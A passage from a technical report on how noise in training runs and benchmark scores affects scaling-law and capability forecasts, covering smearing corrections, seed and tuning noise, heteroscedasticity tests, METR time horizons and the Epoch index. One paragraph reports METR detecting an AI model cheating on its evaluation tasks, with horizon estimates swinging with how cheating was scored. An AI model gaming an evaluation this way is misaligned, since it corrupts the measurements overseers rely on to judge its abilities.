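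OLS still estimates the average of ln y without bias, provided that this average is a straight line in x. The slope is wrong only as a description of how the average of y changes. The slope of the average of ln y equals the slope of the log of the average of y when η has the same distribution at every x, which makes the standard deviation of y a fixed percentage of its mean.

In trade data, with separate terms for each exporting and importing country, the log fit gave an estimated effect of distance almost twice as large as that from a method that models average trade directly. The log fit also implied that a shared colonial history nearly doubles trade, whereas the direct method showed no significant effect. Santos Silva and Tenreyro (2021) later acknowledged in *The Log of Gravity at 15* that the discrepancy is small in many applications.

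How large it is for a scaling law depends on how fast the variance changes. Suppose that the error in ln y is normal with mean zero and variance v(x) = v₀ + s·x, so that the variance changes by s per unit of log compute. The exponential of such an error averages exp(v/2), and therefore

ln E[y] = a + v₀/2 + (m + s/2)·x

where E[y] is the average outcome. The slope for the average outcome is m + s/2, a result that Ai and Norton (2000), in *Standard errors for the retransformation problem with heteroscedasticity*, derive for studies of health spending. For a falling power law, m is −b, so if x is the natural log of compute, the average falls with exponent b − s/2. Noise that grows with scale makes average progress slower than the fitted line suggests.

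For language-model loss the correction is usually tiny. With noise of 0.01 in the loss at 10²⁵ FLOP, the variance of log reducible loss is about 0.0004, and the average loss exceeds the loss on the line by only 0.0001. The correction matters for outcomes that vary by tens of per cent between similar runs, as some measures of capability may. In an invented example, the log of the outcome has a variance of 0.05 at the smallest scale, 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the variance rises by 0.05 with each tenfold increase in compute. It reaches 0.25 at the largest run, 10²² FLOP, and, if the trend continues, 0.40 at the target, 10²⁵ FLOP. The average outcome then exceeds the exponential of the line by 3 per cent at the smallest scale, 13 per cent at the largest run and 22 per cent at the target.

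Error in the fitted line has a similar effect. Exponentiating an unbiased forecast of the log gives a forecast that is too high on average, by a fraction of about half the log forecast's variance. In case B at 10²⁵ FLOP, this bias is 0.1 per cent, far less than the forecast's standard error of 5 per cent.

### Duan's smearing correction

The factor exp(v/2) is right only for normal errors. Duan (1983) proposed a correction, the smearing estimate, that works without knowing the shape of the error distribution. The forecaster exponentiates the line at the target and multiplies the result by the average exponential of the residuals:

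ŷ = exp(a + m·x₀) × (1/n)·Σ exp(rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is run i's residual in natural logarithms. Each residual is an example of the error a new run might have. Duan describes the method as a "low-premium insurance policy" against a wrong assumption about the error distribution. In an application to medical spending, it could outperform the normal correction even when the errors were nearly normal.

The correction pools the residuals from all scales into one factor, so it is valid at the target only if the errors there have the same distribution as the errors in the data. In the invented example, with many runs at each of the five scales, the smearing factor is about 1.08. The correct factor at the target is 1.22, so the corrected forecast of the average is still 12 per cent too low. A single factor moves the whole curve up or down but leaves the slope at m.

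Manning (2002), writing on a Stata mailing list, recommended a separate smearing factor for each group when the variance differs between groups. That works for groups with data, such as categories of patients, but a forecaster has no residuals from 10²⁵ FLOP and so has to extrapolate the variance. In Ai and Norton's procedure, the forecaster would regress the squared residuals on log compute and add half the predicted variance to the log forecast. They warn that a straight line for the variance can produce negative values, which is a real danger when the noise falls with scale and the line extends over several orders of magnitude of compute. An exponential curve avoids negative values, but the forecast then depends on a second extrapolation, fitted to very noisy squared residuals.

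A forecaster who wants the average can also model it directly. Santos Silva and Tenreyro recommend Poisson pseudo-maximum likelihood, which chooses a and m so that the residuals in the original units, y − exp(a + m·x), sum to zero, both on their own and when multiplied by x. The outcome need not be a count or follow a Poisson distribution. If the formula for the average is right, the estimates approach the true curve as the amount of data grows, whatever the variances, though unequal variances still affect the estimates' precision.

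Ordinary nonlinear least squares in the original units has the same advantage but also weights each residual by the predicted outcome. Santos Silva and Tenreyro advise against it for trade, where the largest flows are usually the noisiest, because it gives the most weight to the least reliable data. When loss falls with compute, the smallest runs have the largest predicted losses and so get the most weight. Whether this helps or hurts the fit depends on whether those runs are less noisy than the larger ones.

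### Why the median is easier

Forecasting the median avoids the retransformation problem. Taking an exponential preserves the order of the outcomes, so the median of y is the exponential of the median of ln y. Adding back a fixed floor also preserves the order. If the errors in the log are symmetric about zero at every scale, as normal errors are, their median equals their mean, and exp(a + m·x₀) is the median outcome however the variance changes. In the invented example, the median stays on the fitted line while the average rises to 22 per cent above it.

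The noise may not be symmetric, because a training run that goes wrong can end with a loss far above normal, but no lucky run ends equally far below. If one run in twenty finishes with a loss 50 per cent too high, the average log loss rises by 0.02 while the median barely moves. If such failures were more common at one end of the data, they would tilt the OLS line. Median regression, which minimises the sum of absolute errors instead of squared errors, estimates the median line without assuming symmetry. Santos Silva and Tenreyro mention it as the natural method for anyone who takes the power law to describe medians, provided that few outcomes are zero.

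Choosing the median removes only the bias from retransformation, not the other effects of unequal noise.

### A rule for choosing

The forecaster should first choose which quantity to predict. The median is a sensible target for a developer who will train one large model and wants to know what loss to expect. Someone who will add up or average results over many runs, for example to estimate a total cost, needs the mean. Tuning also affects which loss a curve predicts. The OpenEuroLLM curve describes the lowest loss that Ajroldi and colleagues found at each combination of model size and data across a grid of learning rates and batch sizes, so it forecasts the loss of a well-tuned run. A developer who cannot tune the large model as thoroughly should expect a somewhat higher loss.

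The forecaster should next choose an axis for measuring residuals on which the noise is about the same size at every scale. If repeated runs differ by the same amount at every scale, that axis is the loss. If they differ by the same percentage of the loss, it is log loss, and if they differ by the same percentage of the reducible loss, it is log reducible loss. When the expected curve is also straight on that axis, OLS is appropriate. Otherwise, the forecaster should either fit the curve directly on that axis or use the axis on which it is straight and give the noisier runs less weight. If the formula includes a loss floor E, the fit should estimate E together with the other constants, and the error bar should include the uncertainty in E, unless an error in E would be negligible compared with the reducible loss at the target.

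To forecast a median, the forecaster can exponentiate the fitted line without further correction, as long as the log errors are roughly symmetric. For a mean, smearing is adequate if the log errors have the same variance at all scales, including the target. If they don't, modelling the mean directly is safer. *Why Transform Y?* (Mullahy and Norton, 2022) gives similar advice, based on simulations of skewed outcomes that are sometimes zero. To estimate effects in the original units, it recommends either a straight line fitted to the untransformed outcome or a Poisson regression. Only the Poisson regression suits a long extrapolation of a power law, since the straight line in raw loss gave 1.09 at 10²⁵ FLOP, where the curve gives 1.51.

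## Measuring how training-loss noise changes with scale

The best vertical axis and the size of the error bar both depend on how noise differs between small and large runs, so the forecaster has to measure it. For a single training run,

measured loss = best average loss + tuning excess + seed deviation + sampling error

A scaling law describes the best average loss, which is the loss of a well-tuned model averaged over random seeds and over all text of the relevant kind. A seed is a number that fixes a run's random starting parameters and the order of its data. The tuning excess is the extra loss from imperfect hyperparameters. Sampling error arises because developers test a model on a finite amount of held-out text.

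### Separating the three sources

Sampling error is the easiest to estimate because it requires only one trained model. The developer computes the loss on each held-out sequence, then divides the standard deviation of those losses by the square root of the number of sequences. Ajroldi and colleagues did this with 204,800 sequences and got 0.00063 for a model of about 50 million parameters. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) compared the loss on 100 subsamples of held-out text and estimated the error at 0.001 to 0.002. It used about a fifth as much text, which should roughly double the error by the square-root rule, so the two estimates agree. Ajroldi and colleagues also found that sampling error falls as models grow and train for longer.

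Runs tested on the same held-out text share part of the error in their measured losses. If that text happens to be hard, every measured loss is too high, but this adds no scatter around the fitted line. The forecast weights add up to 1, so a shared error of 0.1 per cent in every loss moves the forecast by 0.1 per cent. Using more held-out text reduces the shared error, but adding training runs tested on the same text does not.

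To measure seed noise, the developer trains the same configuration several times and changes only the seed. The variance between those runs is the seed variance plus any sampling variance the runs do not share. Any correction for sampling error has to subtract that sampling variance from the variance between runs, because variances add and standard deviations do not. In the 50-million-parameter model, the standard deviation across five seeds was 0.0027, and sampling error accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variance.

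Five seeds give a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the deviations are normal, the 95 per cent interval for the true value runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, or 0.0016 to 0.0078 here. With twenty seeds, the interval narrows to 0.76 to 1.46 times the estimate.

Repeating a run does not reveal tuning error, because every repeat has the same hyperparameters. The developer has to vary the hyperparameters instead. Lourie and colleagues held the seeds fixed and drew hundreds of random settings at most model sizes, so the spread in their results is mainly a matter of tuning. A cheaper method is to fit a smooth surface to the losses from a grid of settings and compare the chosen setting with the lowest point on the surface. Ajroldi and colleagues fitted such surfaces to at least 15 combinations of learning rate and batch size for each model size and amount of data. (Batch size is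 the amount of text that the model processes before each adjustment of its parameters.)

### Seed noise in small models

The early measurement by Porian and colleagues suggests that seed noise falls as the loss falls. They trained some of their smaller models with seven seeds each, on 20 tokens per parameter, and compared the spread in loss across seeds with the loss itself at successive points in training. The relationship was roughly linear on logarithmic axes. They turned it into a rule of thumb for two web-text datasets, and used the rule to simulate noise and to weight their later regression.

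| Training text | Standard deviation at high loss | Standard deviation at low loss |
|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | 0.05 above a loss of 7 | 0.002 below a loss of 3 |
| OpenWebText2 | 0.1 above a loss of 6 | 0.01 below a loss of 3 |

On RefinedWeb, the noise falls by a factor of 25 in the loss itself and 11 in log loss. It falls by a factor of about 6 in log reducible loss, using the floor of 1.69 that Hoffmann and colleagues published. The larger runs are less noisy on all three axes, as in case A.

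The rule is a limited guide to how noise changes with scale. It predicts noise from the loss, whatever the model's size. Losses above 7 occur early in training, and the finished runs in a scaling-law fit cover a much narrower range. As the loss falls from 4 to 3, the standard deviation predicted by the RefinedWeb rule falls only from about 0.005 to 0.002. At the lowest losses, the spread between seeds levelled off at about the size of the sampling error, so it is unclear from the data whether seed noise keeps falling. The main experiments covered compute budgets up to 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, well below the largest run in the forecaster's example. Noise also depends on the text. Porian and colleagues suspect that differences in document length made OpenWebText2 noisier.

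The later result from Ajroldi and colleagues fits the RefinedWeb rule. Their fitted law gives a loss of about 3.1 for the model they trained with five seeds. At that loss, the rule predicts a standard deviation of about 0.002, and they measured 0.0027. They also found that seed noise was up to three times larger at higher learning rates or smaller batch sizes.

Developers change the batch size and learning rate as they scale up, so noise can change with scale even if model size has no effect. In the fits by Ajroldi and colleagues, the best batch size grows with model size and data, while the best learning rate falls with model size and rises slightly with data. If a developer uses ten times the compute and splits the increase evenly between model size and data, these fits imply twice the batch size and a learning rate about a third lower. Both changes should reduce the noise in large runs.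 But the seed measurements come from one small model, and a developer who keeps the batch size fixed at every scale may see a different pattern.

*Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports larger figures for a model of 124 million parameters. Changing only the initialisation produced an average gap of 0.011 between two loss curves over the course of training, and changing only the data order produced an average gap of 0.016. These gaps are not comparable with the standard deviation of the final loss, so a forecaster who borrows a noise figure from another paper needs to know which of the two it is.

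### Why tuning error tilts the line

Seed deviations and sampling errors can raise or lower the measured loss, but poor tuning can only raise it. If poor tuning raises every loss by the same percentage, the line moves up and its slope stays the same. If it raises the loss by a larger percentage in the small runs, the line is too steep and the forecast is too low.

Small models are harder to tune. Lourie and colleagues found that 7.9 per cent of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, and 28.1 per cent did at 134 million. At those rates, a developer would need 37 random tries at the smaller size and 10 at the larger for a 95 per cent chance of finding such a setting. With four tries, the chances are 28 and 73 per cent. The tolerance is also wide. When a token has four or five characters, 0.1 bits per character is about 0.3 in loss per token, roughly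 a hundred times the seed noise in the 50-million-parameter model.

Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied the number of settings tried at each size. With 4 settings they saw no scaling law, and with 16 they could not estimate one reliably. A law was visible with 64, but only 256 gave accurate predictions for larger models. Such a search is practical at small sizes. If data grows in step with model size, one run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million or 65,536 runs at 4 million.

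They explain the difference by the effective number of hyperparameters, γ, which is the number of independent directions in which changing the settings noticeably affects the loss near its minimum. Their estimates of γ fell towards one as models grew. Without seed noise, the average gap between the best of M random tries and the true optimum shrinks in proportion to M^(−2/γ). By their calculation, a search that needs 100 tries when γ is 2 needs about 14 when γ is 1 and about 860 when γ is 3.

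This formula gives the size of the tilt in the five-run example. Suppose the forecaster tries 20 random settings at each scale and keeps the best, that γ is 2 for the three smallest runs and 1 for the two largest, and that losses near the optimum span 0.2 in log loss. The average excess is then 0.0095 for the small runs and 0.0009 for the large ones. With the forecast weights for 10²⁵ FLOP, these excesses make the forecast 0.7 per cent too low on average. The excess also varies between searches, with a standard deviation about equal to its average at the small scales, and this variation gives the forecast a standard deviation of 0.8 per cent. Averaging many independent searches of the same size would remove this variation but not the tilt.

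Porian and colleagues found a tilt of this kind in real data when they studied why Kaplan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues disagreed about the best model size for a given compute budget. Their first reproduction used one batch size for all models and, like Kaplan and colleagues, a long warm-up, the phase at the start of training in which the learning rate climbs to its full value. After they corrected the compute count, the best model size on RefinedWeb grew as compute to the power 0.71, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.69 to 0.72. Shortening the warm-up and tuning the learning rate, batch size and one further optimiser setting for each model size lowered the exponent to 0.50. These changes reduced the loss substantially at small scales and only marginally at large ones. The narrow interval around 0.71 accounted for random noise but not for this error.

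Careful tuning can make the excess small. Porian and colleagues estimated that their final settings came within 0.01 of the best loss for models above 15 million parameters trained on more than 10 tokens per parameter. The excess was larger for smaller models and shorter runs. At 901 million parameters, halving the learning rate raised the loss by 0.004 and doubling it raised the loss by 0.021. Even a well-tuned series of runs can therefore have tuning errors several times the seed noise.

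Choosing the lowest of several measured losses creates a smaller bias in the opposite direction, because the lowest loss tends to come from a lucky seed. If ten settings are equally good and the seed noise is 0.0027, the lowest result is about 0.004 below the true average. Retraining the chosen setting with a new seed and using only the new result removes this bias.

### Runs above a billion parameters

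The evidence so far suggests that training loss is less noisy in larger runs, but it covers only runs that finish normally. A run can also diverge, which means its loss climbs and does not recover. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained models of 472 million to 5.2 billion parameters on clean text with random tokens inserted, using 20 seeds for each setting. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. Larger models diverged more often, and depth mattered much more than width. A model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 15 per cent of runs when 5 per cent of the tokens were random.

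These conditions were deliberately harsh. The random tokens came from a set of only five, the most destabilising arrangement that Zhang and colleagues found. The runs stopped after about 5 billion tokens, and none of the 20 runs on clean text diverged at any model size. That result is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The experiment measures how often runs fail, not how much final losses vary among runs that succeed. Large runs of the same family of models can usually agree closely and still occasionally fail badly.

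Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, found a related pattern on ordinary web text. Standard transformer designs diverged at lower learning rates as models grew from 58 to 554 million parameters, so a learning rate copied from a small model may be unstable in a large one. They trained models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, but in their main comparison across model sizes they ran three seeds only for the models with 58 and 134 million parameters.

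In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters with three seeds and fitted a separate scaling law to each seed's runs. The estimated floor of the loss varied by at most 0.02 between seeds, about as much as the results of single runs at 300 million parameters. However, these models saw the same 200 million tokens 8 to 16 times, and their loss fell so quickly with size that the largest model was within 0.04 of the floor. In the OpenEuroLLM example, by contrast, almost half the loss at the largest run is reducible. Kim and colleagues call their check a limited test.

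Developers usually train a frontier model once, and they may also do the largest run in the fit only once. A forecaster can't estimate the noise variance from one run, and the run's distance from the fitted line combines noise with any error in the line. The forecaster therefore has to extrapolate the noise level as well as the loss. The largest run's noise is the hardest to measure, but it also matters most, because that run has a weight of 1.2 in the forecast for 10²⁵ FLOP.

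Forecasters can try several noise levels for the largest run. The seed noise in the 50-million-parameter model was about 0.1 per cent of the loss. If all five runs in the example have noise of that size, the standard error of the OLS forecast is 0.16 per cent. If the largest run is four times as noisy as the others, the standard error is 0.5 per cent, equivalent to misjudging the new model's effective compute by about 10 per cent. Even under this pessimistic assumption, ordinary seed noise is a minor source of error in a loss forecast, and poor tuning at the small scales can easily cause larger errors.

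### Looking for unequal noise in the residuals

A forecaster without repeated runs can only look for unequal noise in the residuals, usually by first plotting them against log compute and checking whether they spread out towards one end. With five runs, this plot can mislead. Suppose the four smaller runs are exact and the largest is too high by ε. The fitted line tilts towards the largest run, leaving residuals of 0.2ε, 0, −0.2ε, −0.4ε and 0.4ε from smallest to largest. The second-largest run has no error, but its residual is as large in magnitude as the largest run's. Dividing each residual by √(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the run's leverage, partly corrects this distortion. Curvature can also look like unequal noise, because a straight line fitted to a curve leaves large residuals in some places and small ones in others.

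The Breusch–Pagan test checks numerically whether the variance of the residuals changes with compute. The forecaster squares the residuals, divides them by their average and regresses the results on log compute. The test statistic is half the explained sum of squares from this second regression. In large samples with normal errors of equal variance, it exceeds 3.84 5 per cent of the time. A common variant, due to Koenker, does not need normal errors. Its statistic is n·R², where n is the number of runs and R² is the share of the variation in the squared residuals that the regression explains, and the threshold is the same. White's test adds the square of log compute to the second regression, so it can also detect noise that peaks or dips in the middle of the compute range. Its statistic is also n·R², but the threshold is 5.99.

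With five runs, White's test cannot detect changing noise at this threshold, because its statistic is the number of runs times R² and so cannot exceed 5. The original Breusch–Pagan statistic cannot reach its threshold of 3.84 either. Its maximum for five evenly spaced runs is 2.0, because the residuals from a fitted line must sum to zero and have no linear trend, which prevents them from concentrating at one end. Koenker's variant can exceed 3.84 for some sets of residuals, but when only the largest run has an error, it equals 3.57 however large the error is. Simulated thresholds would correct for the small sample, but five residuals would still contain very little information about the noise.

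Ten runs give a better test, though still a weak one. Suppose the five larger runs have twice the noise of the five smaller ones. In a very large sample, a straight-line trend would then explain only about 9 per cent of the variation in the squared errors, because most of that variation is chance. With ten runs and equal noise, a chance trend explains 11 per cent on average. R², the share of variation explained, must exceed 38 per cent in Koenker's variant and 60 per cent in White's test to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

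The Goldfeld–Quandt test fits one line to the smaller-scale half of the runs and another to the larger-scale half, then compares the two residual variances. Its chance of detecting extra noise in the larger-scale half can be calculated exactly. The table gives this chance, along with the chance when the forecaster instead repeats runs at two scales and compares the variances directly. All figures assume normal errors, a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and a forecaster who decided in advance to look for more noise at the larger scales.

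| Runs | Noise 2 times as large | 3 times | 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten scales, one run each | 25% | 49% | 67% |
| Two scales, five seeds each | 33% | 63% | 80% |
| Two scales, seven seeds each | 47% | 81% | 93% |
| Two scales, fifteen seeds each | 80% | 99% | over 99% |

Some differences in noise that the test misses have little effect on the standard error. With ten evenly spaced runs from 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP and twice the noise in the larger half, the true standard error at 10²⁵ FLOP is 12 per cent above the textbook one. But if only the largest run is noisier, by a factor of four, the gap is 60 per cent. A single residual from that run provides very little information about its variance, so failing to detect a difference does not justify trusting the textbook formula.

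Repeated small runs are a better use of compute than a test on the residuals. Fifteen seeds at 10¹⁸ FLOP and fifteen at 10²⁰ FLOP would use 15 per cent as much compute as one run at 10²² FLOP, and would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the noise. They would also provide an estimate of the noise at each scale, which a test on the residuals does not. The noise at 10²² FLOP and beyond would still be an extrapolation, and the forecaster should state it as an assumption.

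## Noise in benchmark scores and capability measures

Many forecasts are about a model's capabilities rather than its training loss. Capability measures are usually far noisier than loss, whose seed noise can be as low as 0.1 per cent. The noise in a capability score also depends on the score itself, so it changes as models improve, even if training is equally repeatable at every scale.

### Sampling error in an accuracy

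Suppose a model has probability p of correctly answering a question from some large pool, and a benchmark draws n questions at random. Each answer counts as 1 or 0, so its average and the average of its square are both p, and its variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). The accuracy is the average of n such answers, so its variance is

p(1 − p)/n

Accuracy cannot follow a straight line for long, because it stops at 0 and 1. Forecasters therefore often use the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which has no limits. The slope of the logit with respect to p is 1/(p(1 − p)), so a small error in accuracy grows by that factor. Multiplying the variance of the accuracy by the factor squared gives the variance of the logit:

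1/(n·p(1 − p))

The table gives both for a benchmark of 200 questions.

| True accuracy | S.d. of accuracy | Variance of logit | S.d. of logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 points | 0.020 | 0.14 |
| 90% | 2.1 points | 0.056 | 0.24 |
| 98% | 1.0 point | 0.255 | 0.51 |

As accuracy rises from 50 to 98 per cent, the noise in the accuracy falls by a factor of 3.6 and the noise in the logit rises by the same factor, so the variance is not constant on either scale. The last row is only approximate, because a model with 98 per cent accuracy makes four mistakes on average. It has a 1.8 per cent chance of making none, which would make the logit infinite.

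A benchmark's difficulty determines which runs are noisiest. Suppose the five runs from 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP take a hard test of 200 questions, and their true accuracy rises from 2 to 50 per cent along a straight line in the logit. The line reaches 95 per cent at 10²⁵ FLOP. The smallest run is the noisiest, as in case A, and the true standard error of the forecast is 0.46 logits, about what the textbook formula gives. A range of 1.96 standard errors either side of the forecast runs from 88 to 98 per cent. On an easier test, where accuracy rises from 50 to 98 per cent, the largest run is the noisiest. The textbook formula still gives about 0.46, but the true standard error is 0.66.

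Multiple-choice tests add noise to low scores. A model that guesses among four options averages 25 per cent, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points on 200 questions. Rescaling the score so that guessing counts as zero raises the standard deviation to 4.1 points. At a rescaled score of 5 per cent, the logit has a standard deviation of 0.90, compared with 0.32 at 5 per cent accuracy on a free-response test of the same length.

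These formulas apply when each test uses a fresh draw of questions. Repeating a test on the same questions gives less variation, because some are always easy for the model and others always too hard. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third and has mixed results on the rest. If each attempt in the mixed group has a 50% chance of success, repeating the same tasks produces only a third of the variance in the formula. The other two-thirds come from the choice of tasks, and models that take the same test share part of that error.

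### Differences between training seeds

The sampling formula treats the trained model as fixed, but retraining it with another seed changes p. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and reported that a new initialisation or data order can change accuracy by 2 to 4 per cent. Allen-Zhu warns that a 2 per cent benchmark gain at that scale is often due to chance. Adding test questions does not remove this noise. With 10,000 questions, the standard deviation from sampling is at most half a percentage point, so the differences between seeds can easily be larger.

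Seed noise also varies between benchmarks. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* using PolyPythias, a public set of models from pretraining runs repeated with different seeds. HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Challenge, whose creators selected material that earlier AI systems found hard, were noticeably noisier than the other tests. PolyPythias stops at 410 million parameters, and Haupt and colleagues knew of no other public set with several seeds and several checkpoints. Forecasters therefore have little public evidence of how this noise changes in much larger models.

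Sometimes the results split into two groups. Rosie Zhao and colleagues argued in 2025 that apparent jumps in capability can arise this way. They trained many small models on synthetic tasks and tested them on longer inputs than those in training. Some seeds learned a method that carried over and others did not, and the share that succeeded changed gradually with scale. Suppose a fraction q of seeds scores H and the rest score L. The average is L + q(H − L) and the variance is

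q(1 − q)(H − L)²

If successful runs score 90 per cent (H) and failed runs score 30 per cent (L), the standard deviation is 13 points when one seed in twenty succeeds and 30 points when half do. The noise therefore peaks in the middle of the transition. With one run per scale, the score can appear to jump suddenly even though the average across seeds rises smoothly, and that average may be a score that no run obtains. A forecast of q, the share of seeds that succeed, would be more useful than a line with symmetric error bars.

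### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced a measure based on task length in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it has an even chance of success. METR times skilled people on software tasks, runs each AI model several times on every task and fits the curve

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

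where t is the task's length, h is the horizon and β is the steepness of the decline in success. The fit maximises the likelihood of the observed successes and failures, and it reduces the weight of each task in a large family of similar tasks. METR also reports an 80 per cent horizon, which is h·(1/4)^(1/β).

The precision of h depends on the steepness of the curve and the number of tasks near the horizon. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the 50 per cent horizon is about 12 hours and the 80 per cent horizon about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. With that β, success near the horizon falls by only 10 percentage points each time the task length doubles, so if a lucky choice of tasks raises the measured success rate there by 10 points, the estimated horizon doubles.

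Long tasks are scarce because timing each one takes a skilled person a day or more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or more. METR had human timings for only five of those 31, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. Five tasks in the suite take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, and none takes over 30 hours. With 31 tasks, the success rate has a sampling standard deviation of up to 9 percentage points, enough to change the horizon by a factor of about 1.8.

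Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave the 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours and attributed its width to the benchmark being nearly saturated. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists an upper limit of 60.6 hours from a later version of METR's data file. The next table converts several of METR's intervals into approximate standard deviations of the natural log of the horizon, by dividing the natural log of the ratio of the upper limit to the lower by 3.92. The first four rows come from *Time Horizon 1.1* and the others from Metavert.

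| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Approximate s.d. of log horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min | 0.37 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 min | 32–106 min | 0.31 |
| o3 | 2.0 h | 1.2–3.4 h | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 h | 2.0–8.0 h | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h | 2.7–10.4 h | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 h | 3.9–11.6 h | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h | 5.3–60.6 h | 0.62 |
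| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 h | 8.5–55.1 h | 0.48 |

The noise is lowest for models in the middle of the task range and highest for the two that come closest to the end of it, so it does not rise steadily. The error is still asymmetric after taking logs, since the upper limit for Opus 4.6 is five times the estimate and the lower limit is a little under half of it.

The estimates for the strongest models also depend on how METR analyses the data. In March 2026 METR (2026) corrected an error that had made the fitted curves too shallow, and the correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20 per cent. As a test, METR also counted every attempt by Opus 4.6 at tasks under 15 minutes as a success. This improved the model's record but lowered its estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9, because removing a few failures on easy tasks made the curve steeper. Leaving out the publicly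 available tasks lowered it to 7 hours 11 minutes.

How cheating is scored can matter more than any of these choices. R&D World reported that METR estimated a horizon of about 11.3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it counted cheating attempts as failures, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Discarding the attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR (2026) considered none of the three estimates robust, and detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

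METR updated its measurements again in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the new suite adds much longer tasks, and recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a week. The longer tasks should make time horizon estimates for the newest models more precise, until models reach the end of the new range too.

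### The trend through the horizons

METR summarises progress by fitting a straight line to the log time horizons of record-setting models against release date. For models since 2023, Metavert gives a doubling time of 129 days, with a 95 per cent interval of 104 to 158 days. Faisal reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months from the November update.

METR calculates such intervals by bootstrapping, or repeating the analysis on random resamples of task families, tasks and attempts. Imprecise horizon estimates vary more between resamples, so the interval accounts for differences in precision between models. But bootstrapping does not reduce the influence of the imprecise estimates on the fitted line.

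Suppose a forecaster fits an OLS line to the log horizons of five record models released at equal intervals. The errors are independent, with standard deviations of 0.35 for the first four models and 0.62 for the newest. The true standard error of a forecast one interval ahead is 0.55, a factor of 1.7 in the horizon, but the textbook formula gives about 0.42, a factor of 1.5.

In practice the errors are not independent, which can make the trend more reliable than the individual horizons. If every human time in the suite were too long by the same factor, every log horizon would be too high by the same amount and the slope would not change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found this pattern when reanalysing METR's data. A systematic error in human times as large as the spread between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling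 time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

Errors that differ between short and long tasks change the slope of the trend line. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. When METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, its time-horizon estimates fell by 35 and 57 per cent for two versions of GPT-4, and rose by 55 per cent for GPT-5 and 11 per cent for Opus 4.5. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

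Equal increases in the log of a model's time horizon may not be equal increases in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) models a task's difficulty for AI as a flexible function of the time it takes a human. Difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of a rapid rise between 2 and 30 minutes therefore comes from the tasks rather than from faster progress, and a line fitted across that range may have the wrong slope for longer tasks.

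### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one number per model. It uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. The expected score on a benchmark is

p = 1/(1 + exp(−α(c − d)))

where c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and α determines how sharply scores rise with capability. This makes the logit of the score equal to α(c − d). If d and α are known, a benchmark of n questions therefore estimates c with variance 1/(α²·n·p(1 − p)). Independent benchmarks add precision, so together they give

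Var(c) = 1/Σ α²·n·p(1 − p)

A test on which a model scores 50 per cent provides 13 times as much information as one on which it scores 98 per cent, if n and α are equal. The newest models may have results on only a few tests and score near the ceiling on several of them, in which case their index values are the least precise, as with METR's horizons. An OLS line through the published values gives these models the same weight as models with dozens of informative results. The values are also not independent, because they are all calculated from the same estimated difficulties, and a new set of results can change old values.

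Fitting a line only to recent models makes its slope more uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used this index, among other evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports its main estimate that capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. If models arrive at a steady rate and their scores are equally noisy, the variance of a slope is inversely proportional to the cube of the period's length. A slope from the latest 12 months would then have twice the standard error of one from the preceding 19, before allowing for noisier recent scores.

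### Errors that developers' models share

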